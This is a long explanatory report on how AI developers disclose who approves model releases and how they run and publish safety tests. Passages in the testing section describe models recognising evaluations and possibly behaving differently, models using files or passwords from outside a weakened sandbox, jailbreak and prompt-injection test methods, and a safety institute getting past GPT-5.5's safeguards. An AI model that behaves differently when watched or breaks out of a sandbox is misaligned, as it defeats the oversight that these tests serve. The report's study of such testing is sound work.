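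The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic says it chooses trustees for their expertise in fields including AI safety. Both could be right, since a trustee who understands the risks may still have little power over a particular release.

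The prospectus gives investors a precise rule for what happens if most of the founders leave. If fewer than three remain in their voting group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the group's special share disappears. The safety policy's governance section gives no information about what would happen if a safety officer left.

The table combines the policy of 8 July 2026 with names from the October 2026 prospectus and earlier announcements. The blocking column covers only powers under the policy, because a company's board can ordinarily overrule or dismiss its chief executive anyway.

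| Person or body | Part in the decision | Can block a release under the policy? | Identified in the policy by | Name given elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides, with the officer | Yes | Title | Dario Amodei |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides, with the chief executive | Yes | Title | Jared Kaplan (as of October 2024) |
| Board of directors | Hears afterwards; must approve if marginal risk played a major role | Only in that case | Name of the body | Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell (safety and risk committee) |
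| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Same as the board; can also request external review | Only in that case | Name of the body | Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) |

### What a signature adds

A company's officers and directors sign its prospectus, as the commentary site The State of AI noted before Anthropic published the final text of its own. Under American securities law, the signatories include the chief executive, the top finance and accounting officers, and at least a majority of the board. Investors who lose money can sue them personally over a materially false statement. Directors and officers can defend themselves by showing that they reasonably investigated the facts and believed what they signed.

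In a draft prospectus described by Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic admitted that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". System cards and risk reports contain similar admissions, but a prospectus names people who are responsible for it and could lose money if it misleads investors.

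The same draft gave no figure for Anthropic's safety spending. The company has separately reported that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July. The Responsible Scaling Officer's listed duties include making sure that the policy has enough resources, but one week of data is limited evidence of whether the officer is doing so.

Securities filings have other limits as a source of names. They are meant to protect investors, so a person harmed by a model would generally have no claim based on the prospectus. They identify directors and the most senior executives, who may not be the people who approved a particular model. Some developers don't file them. OpenAI, for example, has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, according to CNA. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, but a filing that covers rockets and satellites as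 well as AI need not identify who approves a new chatbot. The same limit applies to filings by Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft, which have been listed for years.

### Companies outside the AI industry

Companies in other industries also report having committees more often than they describe how they make decisions. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examines public information on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, including Vodafone, the chemicals company BASF and the Brazilian bank Bradesco. Most of these companies use AI but do not develop foundation models, so the figures don't measure how AI developers behave.

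Forty per cent of the companies report that their board or a committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees the AI systems themselves. A company's directors could discuss AI twice a year, for example, without anyone having the job of correcting a system that wrongly rejects loan applicants.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies mention policies and committees more often than they give evidence of controls, dedicated resources or ways to escalate a problem. They want companies to explain who makes decisions and what happens when something goes wrong. In their figures, 40% of companies report some oversight, but these companies may not name the people who carry it out. Some of the other 60% may have a committee that they haven't mentioned in public, and the figures don't show how many.

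A bank that uses a chatbot also depends on its supplier's disclosures. If the bank names the executive who approved the chatbot for customers, that person can answer for the decision to use it but probably can't explain why the developer considered the underlying model safe. Someone would have to ask the developer's staff about that.

### The case for naming individuals

The simplest argument for naming people is that someone should be able to answer questions. If a released model causes serious harm, legislators and courts will want to know what the company knew at the time. It is harder for a company to send a spokesperson who took no part in the decision if its own documents name the person who approved the release. Allison-Hope and Wallace made a similar complaint about corporate reports.

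Naming the officer who approves a model also lets outsiders check for conflicts of interest. Without a name, they can't tell whether that officer leads the team that built the model or has a large shareholding, or whether the post is vacant.

Naming people may also change how they behave before anything goes wrong. An executive who knows her name will appear on a decision has more reason to read the test results, and to insist that the company record her objections if colleagues overrule her. This is plausible but hard to test, because so few AI developers name anyone.

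### The case against

Companies could use a named safety officer as a scapegoat. Suppose a developer names its head of safety, who recommends against a release, and the chief executive goes ahead anyway. If the model then causes harm, the public will blame the head of safety. Being named would be especially unfair to someone who is responsible on paper but has no power to stop a release. Developers can avoid this by naming the person with the final say and making clear who only gave advice.

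The risk of harassment is a stronger reason not to name some staff than others. AI attracts intense feelings, and a researcher who ran a test on biological weapons has good reason to want to stay anonymous. But chief executives and directors of large companies are already public figures, so disclosing that one of them approved a release adds little to the attention they get.

Many decisions are also collective. By the time a risk report reaches Anthropic's chief executive, experts have drafted it, colleagues have criticised it, and outsiders may have commented. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). This is a good reason not to treat the final approver as the sole cause of a disaster, but a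 weak reason to keep the approver's name secret, because somebody still had the power to stop the release. If a committee decides by vote, the company can name its members.

Staff turnover is mostly a practical nuisance for a developer that names the people responsible. A document that names someone will go out of date when that person leaves, but its descriptions of models and tests will go out of date too. Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between April and July 2026, so changing a name would have added very little work. Keeping the old versions online would also show readers who held the post when the company made an earlier decision.

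Naming people may also make them more cautious about what they publish. An executive who expects a lawsuit has a reason to replace frank admissions in a risk report with statements that no one could prove false. The report would then be less useful, even though it would be clearer who was responsible. This is a better argument against heavy personal liability than against publishing names.

There is a strong case for naming the person who makes the final decision and the directors who oversee it. The case for naming evaluators and junior advisers is much weaker, because their job titles and independence matter more to readers than their identities.

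### A comparison with finance

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign a certification of each annual and quarterly report. Congress passed the act after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The executives must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly makes a false certification can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

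A developer could adopt the same idea without the criminal penalties by having its chief executive sign each system card or risk report. The signature would be worth less than in finance, at least for now, because accountants have long-established standards for what counts as revenue or a debt, while AI developers largely choose their own tests and thresholds. An executive could honestly certify that the company had followed its procedures even if those procedures were poor.

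A signature also doesn't show what the signatory knew. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, former head of the health care company HealthSouth, in the first trial of a chief executive under the Act. He had signed the company's accounts, but argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. An AI executive could use the same defence about a dangerous test result, unless the company had recorded which results the executive saw before approving the release.

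## What do developers say about how they test a system before release?

Developers usually publish which risks they tested for and what they concluded, but they say much less about how they ran the tests. Readers can badly misjudge a result if the developer leaves out any one of nine details: the risk tested, the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the tools and effort allowed, the number of trials, who or what graded the answers, how well people did on the same task, what score would have caused concern, and who ran the test.

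### The risk, the model and its safeguards

"Biological risk" covers abilities that differ greatly in seriousness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September, distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which relate to making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having only CB-1 capabilities. If a company said only that a model was "below our biology threshold", readers would not know which of the two it meant.

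A test can also measure the wrong behaviour. Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that refused every question about suicide would score well while failing people who needed to know where to get help. Anthropic made this point in advice on test design, which Ryan covers in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company also warned that a model may respond well to a user's first message but give in by the fifth. Readers therefore need to know what counted as a good answer and how long the conversations were.

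The tested model may differ from the released one, because developers often keep training until shortly before release. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, received an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That makes a reassuring result much stronger evidence about the released model than it would be if the early version had been weaker.

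Safeguards affect test results because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. A developer testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon should switch off the filters that block such requests, and perhaps use a version with less safety training, but it should leave everything on when testing what customers will get. Anthropic used a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training in a test of covert influence operations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company ran its general safety tests without the surrounding safeguards but kept its protections for teenagers on when testing how the model treats users under 18.

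A reader could misinterpret a test result without knowing whether safeguards were on. In a test using 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). With safeguards on, Opus 5.5 might have refused some of the work, which would have exaggerated Mythos's lead.

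According to the same article, Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 in a more restricted form called Fable 5.2, and when Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. A tester who sent biology questions to Fable with its safeguards on could therefore end up partly measuring Opus 5.

### Effort and number of trials

A model with software tools and several hours can complete tasks that it would fail in a single reply. Developers often limit effort in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 a few days after publication, changing the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". The correction affects how to interpret a failure, because a model that fails without a limit probably lacks the ability rather than needing more tokens.

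A system that resists almost every attack can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the model will follow them. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time at the new rate, compared with about 98% at the old one.

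Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

Small samples give imprecise results. In a biology exercise that thezvi quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card, 13 of the 16 people who worked on one scenario thought they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model. That is 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 93%. For the 1,829 vulnerabilities, the equivalent margin is about 1.4 percentage points either way.

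Even a large test can't show which of two models is better when their results are very close. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. If both models faced the same 1,800 scenarios, they differed by about four cases, which could easily be chance. Mythos 5.1 was clearly worse, at 21%.

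### Graders and human comparisons

Developers increasingly use another AI model to judge which answers count as dangerous. Anthropic recommends checking these graders against human experts. It also warns that results can change if testers use multiple-choice questions instead of open ones, or reorder the options. Unless developers explain how they graded the answers, readers may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

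Configuration errors are another reason to publish the settings. On 22 September 2026, almost three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It noted the correction in the card's change log. Readers of a card without such a log would be unlikely to spot a similar error.

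Comparing people who use a model with people who have only the internet helps show what the model adds. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In July 2025, the institute listed no such trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI, although some of them may have run trials without publishing them.

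Comparisons with earlier models are easier to run but less useful. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the average number of critical failures in virology plans that people wrote with different models. It was 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. People did best with the newest model, but the figures don't show how they would have done without one. They also did better with Opus 4.5 than with its successor, Opus 4.6, which suggests that a difference of one failure may not mean much.

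The 16-hour exercise with Mythos 5.2 had a different weakness, because participants' belief that they couldn't have finished without the model is weaker evidence than a control group that tried and failed. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. This estimate is helpful, but nobody tested it by doing the work without the model.

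### Pass marks

Even when a developer reports every score accurately, readers may not know whether the scores are worrying. Discussing the Mythos 5.2 biology results, thezvi accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not reached CB-2, but complains that the company should make clear what higher scores would have changed that conclusion. A company that decides which scores are too high only after seeing the results can always find a reason why a slightly better model is still acceptable.

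A developer can also change the thresholds it tests against. The threshold in Anthropic's policy was once whether a model could significantly help people trying to make new biological or chemical weapons. By May 2026 it was whether the model could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out that this is harder to reach, and that the system card called the change a clarification while the policy called it a revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this updated threshold, and another for automated AI research, among the changes since its previous report. There may be good reasons for both changes, but a reader who compares "threshold not reached" in two system cards could be comparing different thresholds.

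The headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separate the tests the company used to assess its High and Critical thresholds from "additional informational assessments". Readers can at least tell which results were supposed to affect the decision.

### Who ran the test

Developers sometimes mention outside testers in a single sentence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names the evaluators METR and Frontier Design. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But a reader can't tell from a name what the evaluator examined, how long it had, or whether it agreed with the developer.

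METR (2026) examined two claims about Opus 5.5: that using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR's staff had access for 10 business days through an API, the connection that software developers use, and tested the model on five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments.

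METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. (How far such arrangements limit an evaluator's independence is a separate problem.)

METR also said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic writes in the system card's executive summary that Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace its researchers, that internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". These statements can both be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's summary might think METR had checked the threshold.

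This distinction became more important within two months. According to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. The estimate was for a newer internal model, not Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2. It is so close to a doubling that whether it reaches the threshold depends on how Anthropic defines "sustained" and how much of the gain it attributes to AI. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold, and thezvi strongly disagreed.

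### A jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI describes its jailbreak tests in some detail, and they involve a risk that most developers test. In the simplest test, OpenAI used AI models to write a fixed set of prompts intended to trick its chatbots into helping with biological, violent or cyber harm. It then measured how often each chatbot refused to give unsafe help.

| What a reader needs | What OpenAI discloses with the test |
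|---|---|
| Risk | Jailbreaks that obtain help with biological, violent or cyber harm |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| Safeguards | Off, so the test covers the model alone |
| Tools and effort | Fixed prompts; a second test uses attackers that adapt over several messages |
| Number of trials | 95% confidence intervals show the uncertainty |
| Grader | OpenAI explains what counts as success but not whether people or AI did the grading |
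| Human comparison | None; the attackers are AI models, and the comparison is with earlier chatbots |
| Pass mark | No minimum refusal rate |
| Who ran it | OpenAI |

This description is better than most, and it gives readers enough detail to find the test's main weakness. The attacking models were instructed to break GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts were designed to work on earlier GPT models. Astra's two predecessors were therefore bound to do badly, so the gap between their results and Astra's probably exaggerates how much safer Astra would be against an attacker who designed prompts for it.

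OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half the prompts from a "held-out" attacker, which it had not used to produce training data. A model that had only learned to recognise the attacks in its training would do worse on that half. In the second test, the attackers read each reply and adjust their next message, which is closer to what a persistent person would do. These attackers were also held out, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

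OpenAI does not say who or what graded the refusals. This omission matters because an AI grader might miss a reply that declines politely and then gives away something useful. The lack of a stated pass mark matters less, because OpenAI presents the test as a measure of improvement and of only one layer of protection. It would matter more if OpenAI relied on this result alone to justify releasing the model.

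### How Google, Meta and xAI describe similar tests

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documents that five companies published for models released in 2025. They found that xAI's Grok 4.1 document concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge. Google's Gemini 3 document had detailed sections on safety evaluations and severe risks, and also covered the model's design and training data. Meta's Llama 4 document emphasized safeguards and critical risks, but also the model's environmental footprint and how to run it on smaller computers. OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety section of the five, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card reported on the whole system in the most detail.

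The three companies also reported their results differently. xAI gave the share of harmful requests that Grok 4.1 answered, with and without a jailbreak. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro's content safety results mainly as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which show whether the model improved but not how often it still failed. In its Llama 4 model card, Meta described adversarial testing by its own staff and outside experts but did not give a success rate for their attacks.

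On this evidence, OpenAI disclosed more about its jailbreak test in 2026 than Google or Meta did about theirs in 2025, and xAI was somewhere in between. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI has had an extra year and the other three have since released newer models. More recently, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming, in which specialists try to break the model's safeguards. Its Gemini documents report content safety separately from advanced capabilities.

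A long document can also score well without answering the nine questions. Mamirov and colleagues used three AI models to judge whether companies' public documentation covered each topic on a list in detail, superficially or not at all. xAI scored about 80%, among the best, although it had come joint last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their newer scorecard weights safety topics such as jailbreaks and deception heavily, but it has no separate entry for the number of trials, the grader or the pass mark.

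### How often developers give enough detail

The transparency index covers testing methods more directly, and most companies did poorly. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to test their flagship models extensively but often reveal little about how they do it. Two of the 13 companies released the code and prompts for their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Five companies named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risk.

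No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can answer them correctly from memory, so its score can overstate how well it handles new ones. Overlap can also make a model look safer than it is, if the developer trains it to refuse the exact prompts in a safety test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an error about whether the model had trained on test questions. Anthropic first wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but it had mixed these with the public test questions and trained on both. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test questions with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training. ARC-AGI-1 tests reasoning, but the same mistake could occur in a test of danger.

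### Proposed reporting standards

Several groups have proposed standard formats, partly because existing documents are inconsistent. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the five companies' documents and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Material on evaluation appeared under 52 of those names.

The most ambitious proposal is *Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026. Reuel, Chim and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on how to test AI and interviewed engineers, evaluators and policy staff. They combined the results into a framework covering a test's design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. It includes almost everything on the list of nine, as well as whether the developer checked for overlap and whether the model might have recognised the test.

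Evaluation Cards is a working website that collects information from existing databases, so developers don't have to fill in a form. The team chose this design because earlier forms and checklists created extra work and few developers adopted them. The site covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 102,000 results, and offers separate views for researchers and policymakers.

An Evaluation Card shows where each score came from. For example, someone might claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics test. A reader could use the card to trace that figure to the advanced section of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A score on the whole test might be quite different.

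The cards also flag four kinds of problem:

- missing settings that someone would need to repeat the test
- gaps in the documentation
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the result
- differences in set-up or scores between reports of the same test

Reuel and colleagues used the system to audit public reporting and found large gaps. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and developers had filled in none. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation complete.

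The study found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers usually had no other result to compare. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in just over half of cases.

These figures describe a database, so a blank field could mean that nobody entered information the developer had published. Most of the tests that matter for severe risks are also private, so a website that collects public results can cover few of them. The audit is good evidence that published scores are hard to compare, but weaker evidence about how carefully a particular developer tested for, say, biological risk.

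STREAM, a 2025 proposal, is specifically for tests of chemical and biological risk. Developers following it would explain which threat a test represents, how they drew out the model's full abilities, and how human experts performed. Of the proposals, it most closely matches the dangerous-capability sections of a system card, and it would have given readers of the Mythos 5.2 biology results much of the information thezvi wanted.

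Audit Cards, also from 2025, focus on the evaluators, including who they were, what access they had and who reviewed their work. METR's note on its agreement with Anthropic already includes some of this information. Eval Factsheets are questionnaires about the test itself, such as who built it, what it is supposed to measure and why people should trust it. EvalCards, a separate proposal, would briefly summarize a model's capability and safety results.

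According to Reuel and colleagues, each of these formats covers only part of what a report should contain, and none stores the records of individual test runs. A developer could combine them, for example by using STREAM for its biology tests and adding a paragraph about outside evaluators modeled on an Audit Card. Getting companies to adopt any of them is harder, since none is compulsory.

### Training to the test

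Publishing details of a test can make it less useful. If the questions and grading rules are online, a developer can train its next model on them, either deliberately or by accident through text collected from the web. The model's score would then improve even if the model were no safer, so a developer has a legitimate reason to keep parts of a good test private.

But disclosing most of the nine facts would not help anyone cheat. A company can say that it ran a test 500 times with the safeguards off, and that two biologists graded the answers, without revealing any questions. If the developer wrote the test, secrecy protects it from rival companies and accidental copying, but the developer reporting the score already has the questions.

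The prompts and detailed grading rules are a harder case, because outsiders need them to reproduce a result. A developer could publish its code and a sample of the prompts, give the full set to an outside evaluator, and replace the questions regularly. It could also set aside some material that it never uses in training, as OpenAI does. On 9 September OpenAI updated the Astra card to show which alignment tests (tests of whether a model respects its instructions and limits) it had built after training the model. Disclosing this takes almost no effort and helps readers decide how far to trust the scores.

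Models may also learn to recognise tests. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a developer publishes a test scenario word for word, the text could end up in later models' training data and make the scenario easier for them to recognise.

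This is a good reason to keep the wording of scenarios private while they are in use, but not to withhold the number of trials or the pass mark. Developers should also disclose more about how they check whether a model has recognised a test, because a model that behaves well in 97% of scenarios may behave differently when it has no reason to suspect a test.

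## Which test results are published, and when?

AI developers nearly always publish the results of their capability tests, but they publish the results of their risk tests much less often. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies disclosed capability evaluations. Four disclosed risk evaluations when they released their model, and three disclosed how well their safeguards worked.

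### Capabilities, risks and safeguards

Midjourney, which makes image models, was the only company without capability results. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at release, and all but AI21 Labs also published results on their safeguards. The index sets the same deadline for capabilities and risks, so a stricter rule for risk results can't explain why 12 companies published capability results and only four published risk results.

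More companies list risks than measure them. Nine named the risks they considered, and eight named the safeguards they added in the later stages of training. Amazon, for example, explained which risk each safeguard addresses but did not earn the index's point for showing whether the safeguards work.

Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial explanation. A high score in coding or mathematics helps sell a model, while a published risk result could help an injured customer sue. Companies seem willing to publish documents that reduce their legal risk. All 13 publish terms of use, which Wan and colleagues note can help a developer defend itself in court.

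This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Google and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers in the same countries, yet only OpenAI earned the point for risk results. Good safety scores can also help sales. IBM advertises its Granite models as safe, and it published its scores.

The count of four also hides differences in how much companies publish. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a July 2025 comparison, begins its entries for both Meta and Anthropic with "Yes". It records that Meta tested for chemical, biological and similar risks but gave no figures and almost no detail. For cyberattacks, Anthropic gave results from 58 hacking exercises, three simulated networks and a public set of 39 challenges.

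### A review of Chinese developers

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much larger count, limited to China. According to The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if the company had published a specific safety result for a named model. The result could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis did not count a company's general claim that it had evaluated a model for safety. It accepted either a figure or a substantive conclusion, and looked in model cards, launch notes and technical reports, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

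The reviewers found a matching result for 31 releases (3.6%). For nine of those (1.1% of all releases), the result was available at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. Press accounts of the review don't explain the other 13. The companies behind them may have published something about safety that was too vague to count.

For 22 of the 31 releases with a published test result, the result was not yet public on launch day. Several of these companies let anyone download their models, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that a developer can't take such a model back if it later proves dangerous.

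The 3.6% figure depends heavily on how SemiAnalysis counted. The 857 releases include 116 research models and 741 meant for products, and the researchers did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published a safety result only for the largest, it would score 12.5%. A company that released only the largest size and published the same result would score 100%.

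This strictness makes sense because a smaller version may be easier to jailbreak than the one the company tested. But the percentage doesn't measure how many widely used models have published results. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name and count their versions differently. The review also goes back to 2021, when few developers published safety results.

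SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Its 3.6% isn't comparable with the transparency index's four companies out of 13 either, because the index examines only one flagship model per company. On that index, Alibaba and DeepSeek earned no point for publishing risk results at release, and neither did Amazon, Google, Meta or xAI.

The SemiAnalysis review also reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. A single counterexample would disprove this, however versions are counted.

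The companies may have run many tests privately. DeepSeek says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, a general statement of the kind SemiAnalysis excluded. A Chinese standard for generative AI names more than 30 safety risks and sets out specific procedures for companies to follow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard.

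Some results also come from other organisations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, invited companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect poor results can choose not to take part.

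Chinese developers vary in their practices, and they sometimes publish bad results. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure deep in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said a separate risk control system had solved the problem, but Lingua Sinica's tests on DeepSeek's website cast doubt on that. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) ranks this and one other recent step among the most significant by any Chinese developer.

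### Late and missing cards

American companies have also published results late. The table covers cases from 2025 and 2026, including one in which the card was published on time. Most are included because journalists noticed a problem, so they don't show how common delays are.

| System | Released | Card published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
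| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an "experimental" model | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | By 19 February 2026 | None |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | Beta by early April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | At least a few days after the beta |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | July 2026 | Unclear |
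| xAI Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | None at launch, according to Forkast | – |

Google said it had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published a card. If testing was finished, Google had results on the day of release that it hadn't shared with users, and the delay was in writing up and approving the document.

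Calling the model "experimental" doesn't change this much. Google had already released it to the public, and harmful advice is no less harmful when it comes from an experimental model. The label did give Google a reason to treat the model card as due later. Google published the card in April, two months before it declared the model generally available.

OpenAI said it had tested Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, before offering it to its highest-paying subscribers. It published the system card, which describes the tests, as it extended the tool to more customers. OpenAI said it would not publish a card for GPT-4.1 because the model was not at the frontier. Readers at least knew not to wait for one, but a model can be unsafe even if it is not the company's most capable.

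xAI released Grok 4 without a card and claimed to have evaluated it internally, but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). When the card appeared six weeks later, many customers had presumably already decided whether to use the model.

xAI's card for Grok 4.20, dated 7 April, came after the beta release but before the model became generally available to Google Cloud's business customers. gu-log's blog post *Grok 4.20 Beta* describes three versions of the beta that people could already choose from, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives 14 April as the date of general availability there. California's deadline for transparency reports depends on when others can use the model, so calling a release a beta may not be enough to postpone the deadline.

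Press reports about missing cards can be wrong or go out of date. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that xAI had released Grok 4.5 with no model card and no safety benchmarks. *Grok 4.5* (2026), a reference page on a personal website, gives the release date as 8 July, and xAI had published a card before the end of that month, possibly after Forkast's article. In August, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) called Grok 4.6 the second model in a row without a card. Grok 4.5 had a card by then, so the claim about Grok 4.6 needs checking too.

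Google has published at least one model card on time. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* dates that model's release to 19 February 2026, and *Model cards*, a list on Google DeepMind's website, shows that Google last updated the card on the same day, so it can't have been late. The list is less useful for models whose cards were last updated after release, because Google may have either published the card late or revised it.

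A result can also be out of date by the time a developer publishes it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

### Are cards getting shorter?

Model cards aren't steadily getting shorter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says it includes more essential information than previous cards, particularly about training data, distribution and intended uses. Those additions are useful to software developers, but they aren't test results.

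For smaller models, Google often refers readers to another model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations and acceptable uses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the card for a later model, refers them to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for those subjects and for the approach to safety evaluation.

This is reasonable if the two models share their limitations and Google tested them in the same way. But it makes the cards harder to use as a record, because any revision to the older card also changes what readers learn about the newer model, and someone who saved only the newer card would not notice.

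xAI has changed what its cards are for. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company set out to assess the model's safety. It promised methods and results for biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as for malicious use and loss of control. Three months later, xAI wrote that the "primary purpose" of the Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities, so that readers would know where it was most useful. It also promised never to secretly switch customers to a weaker model.

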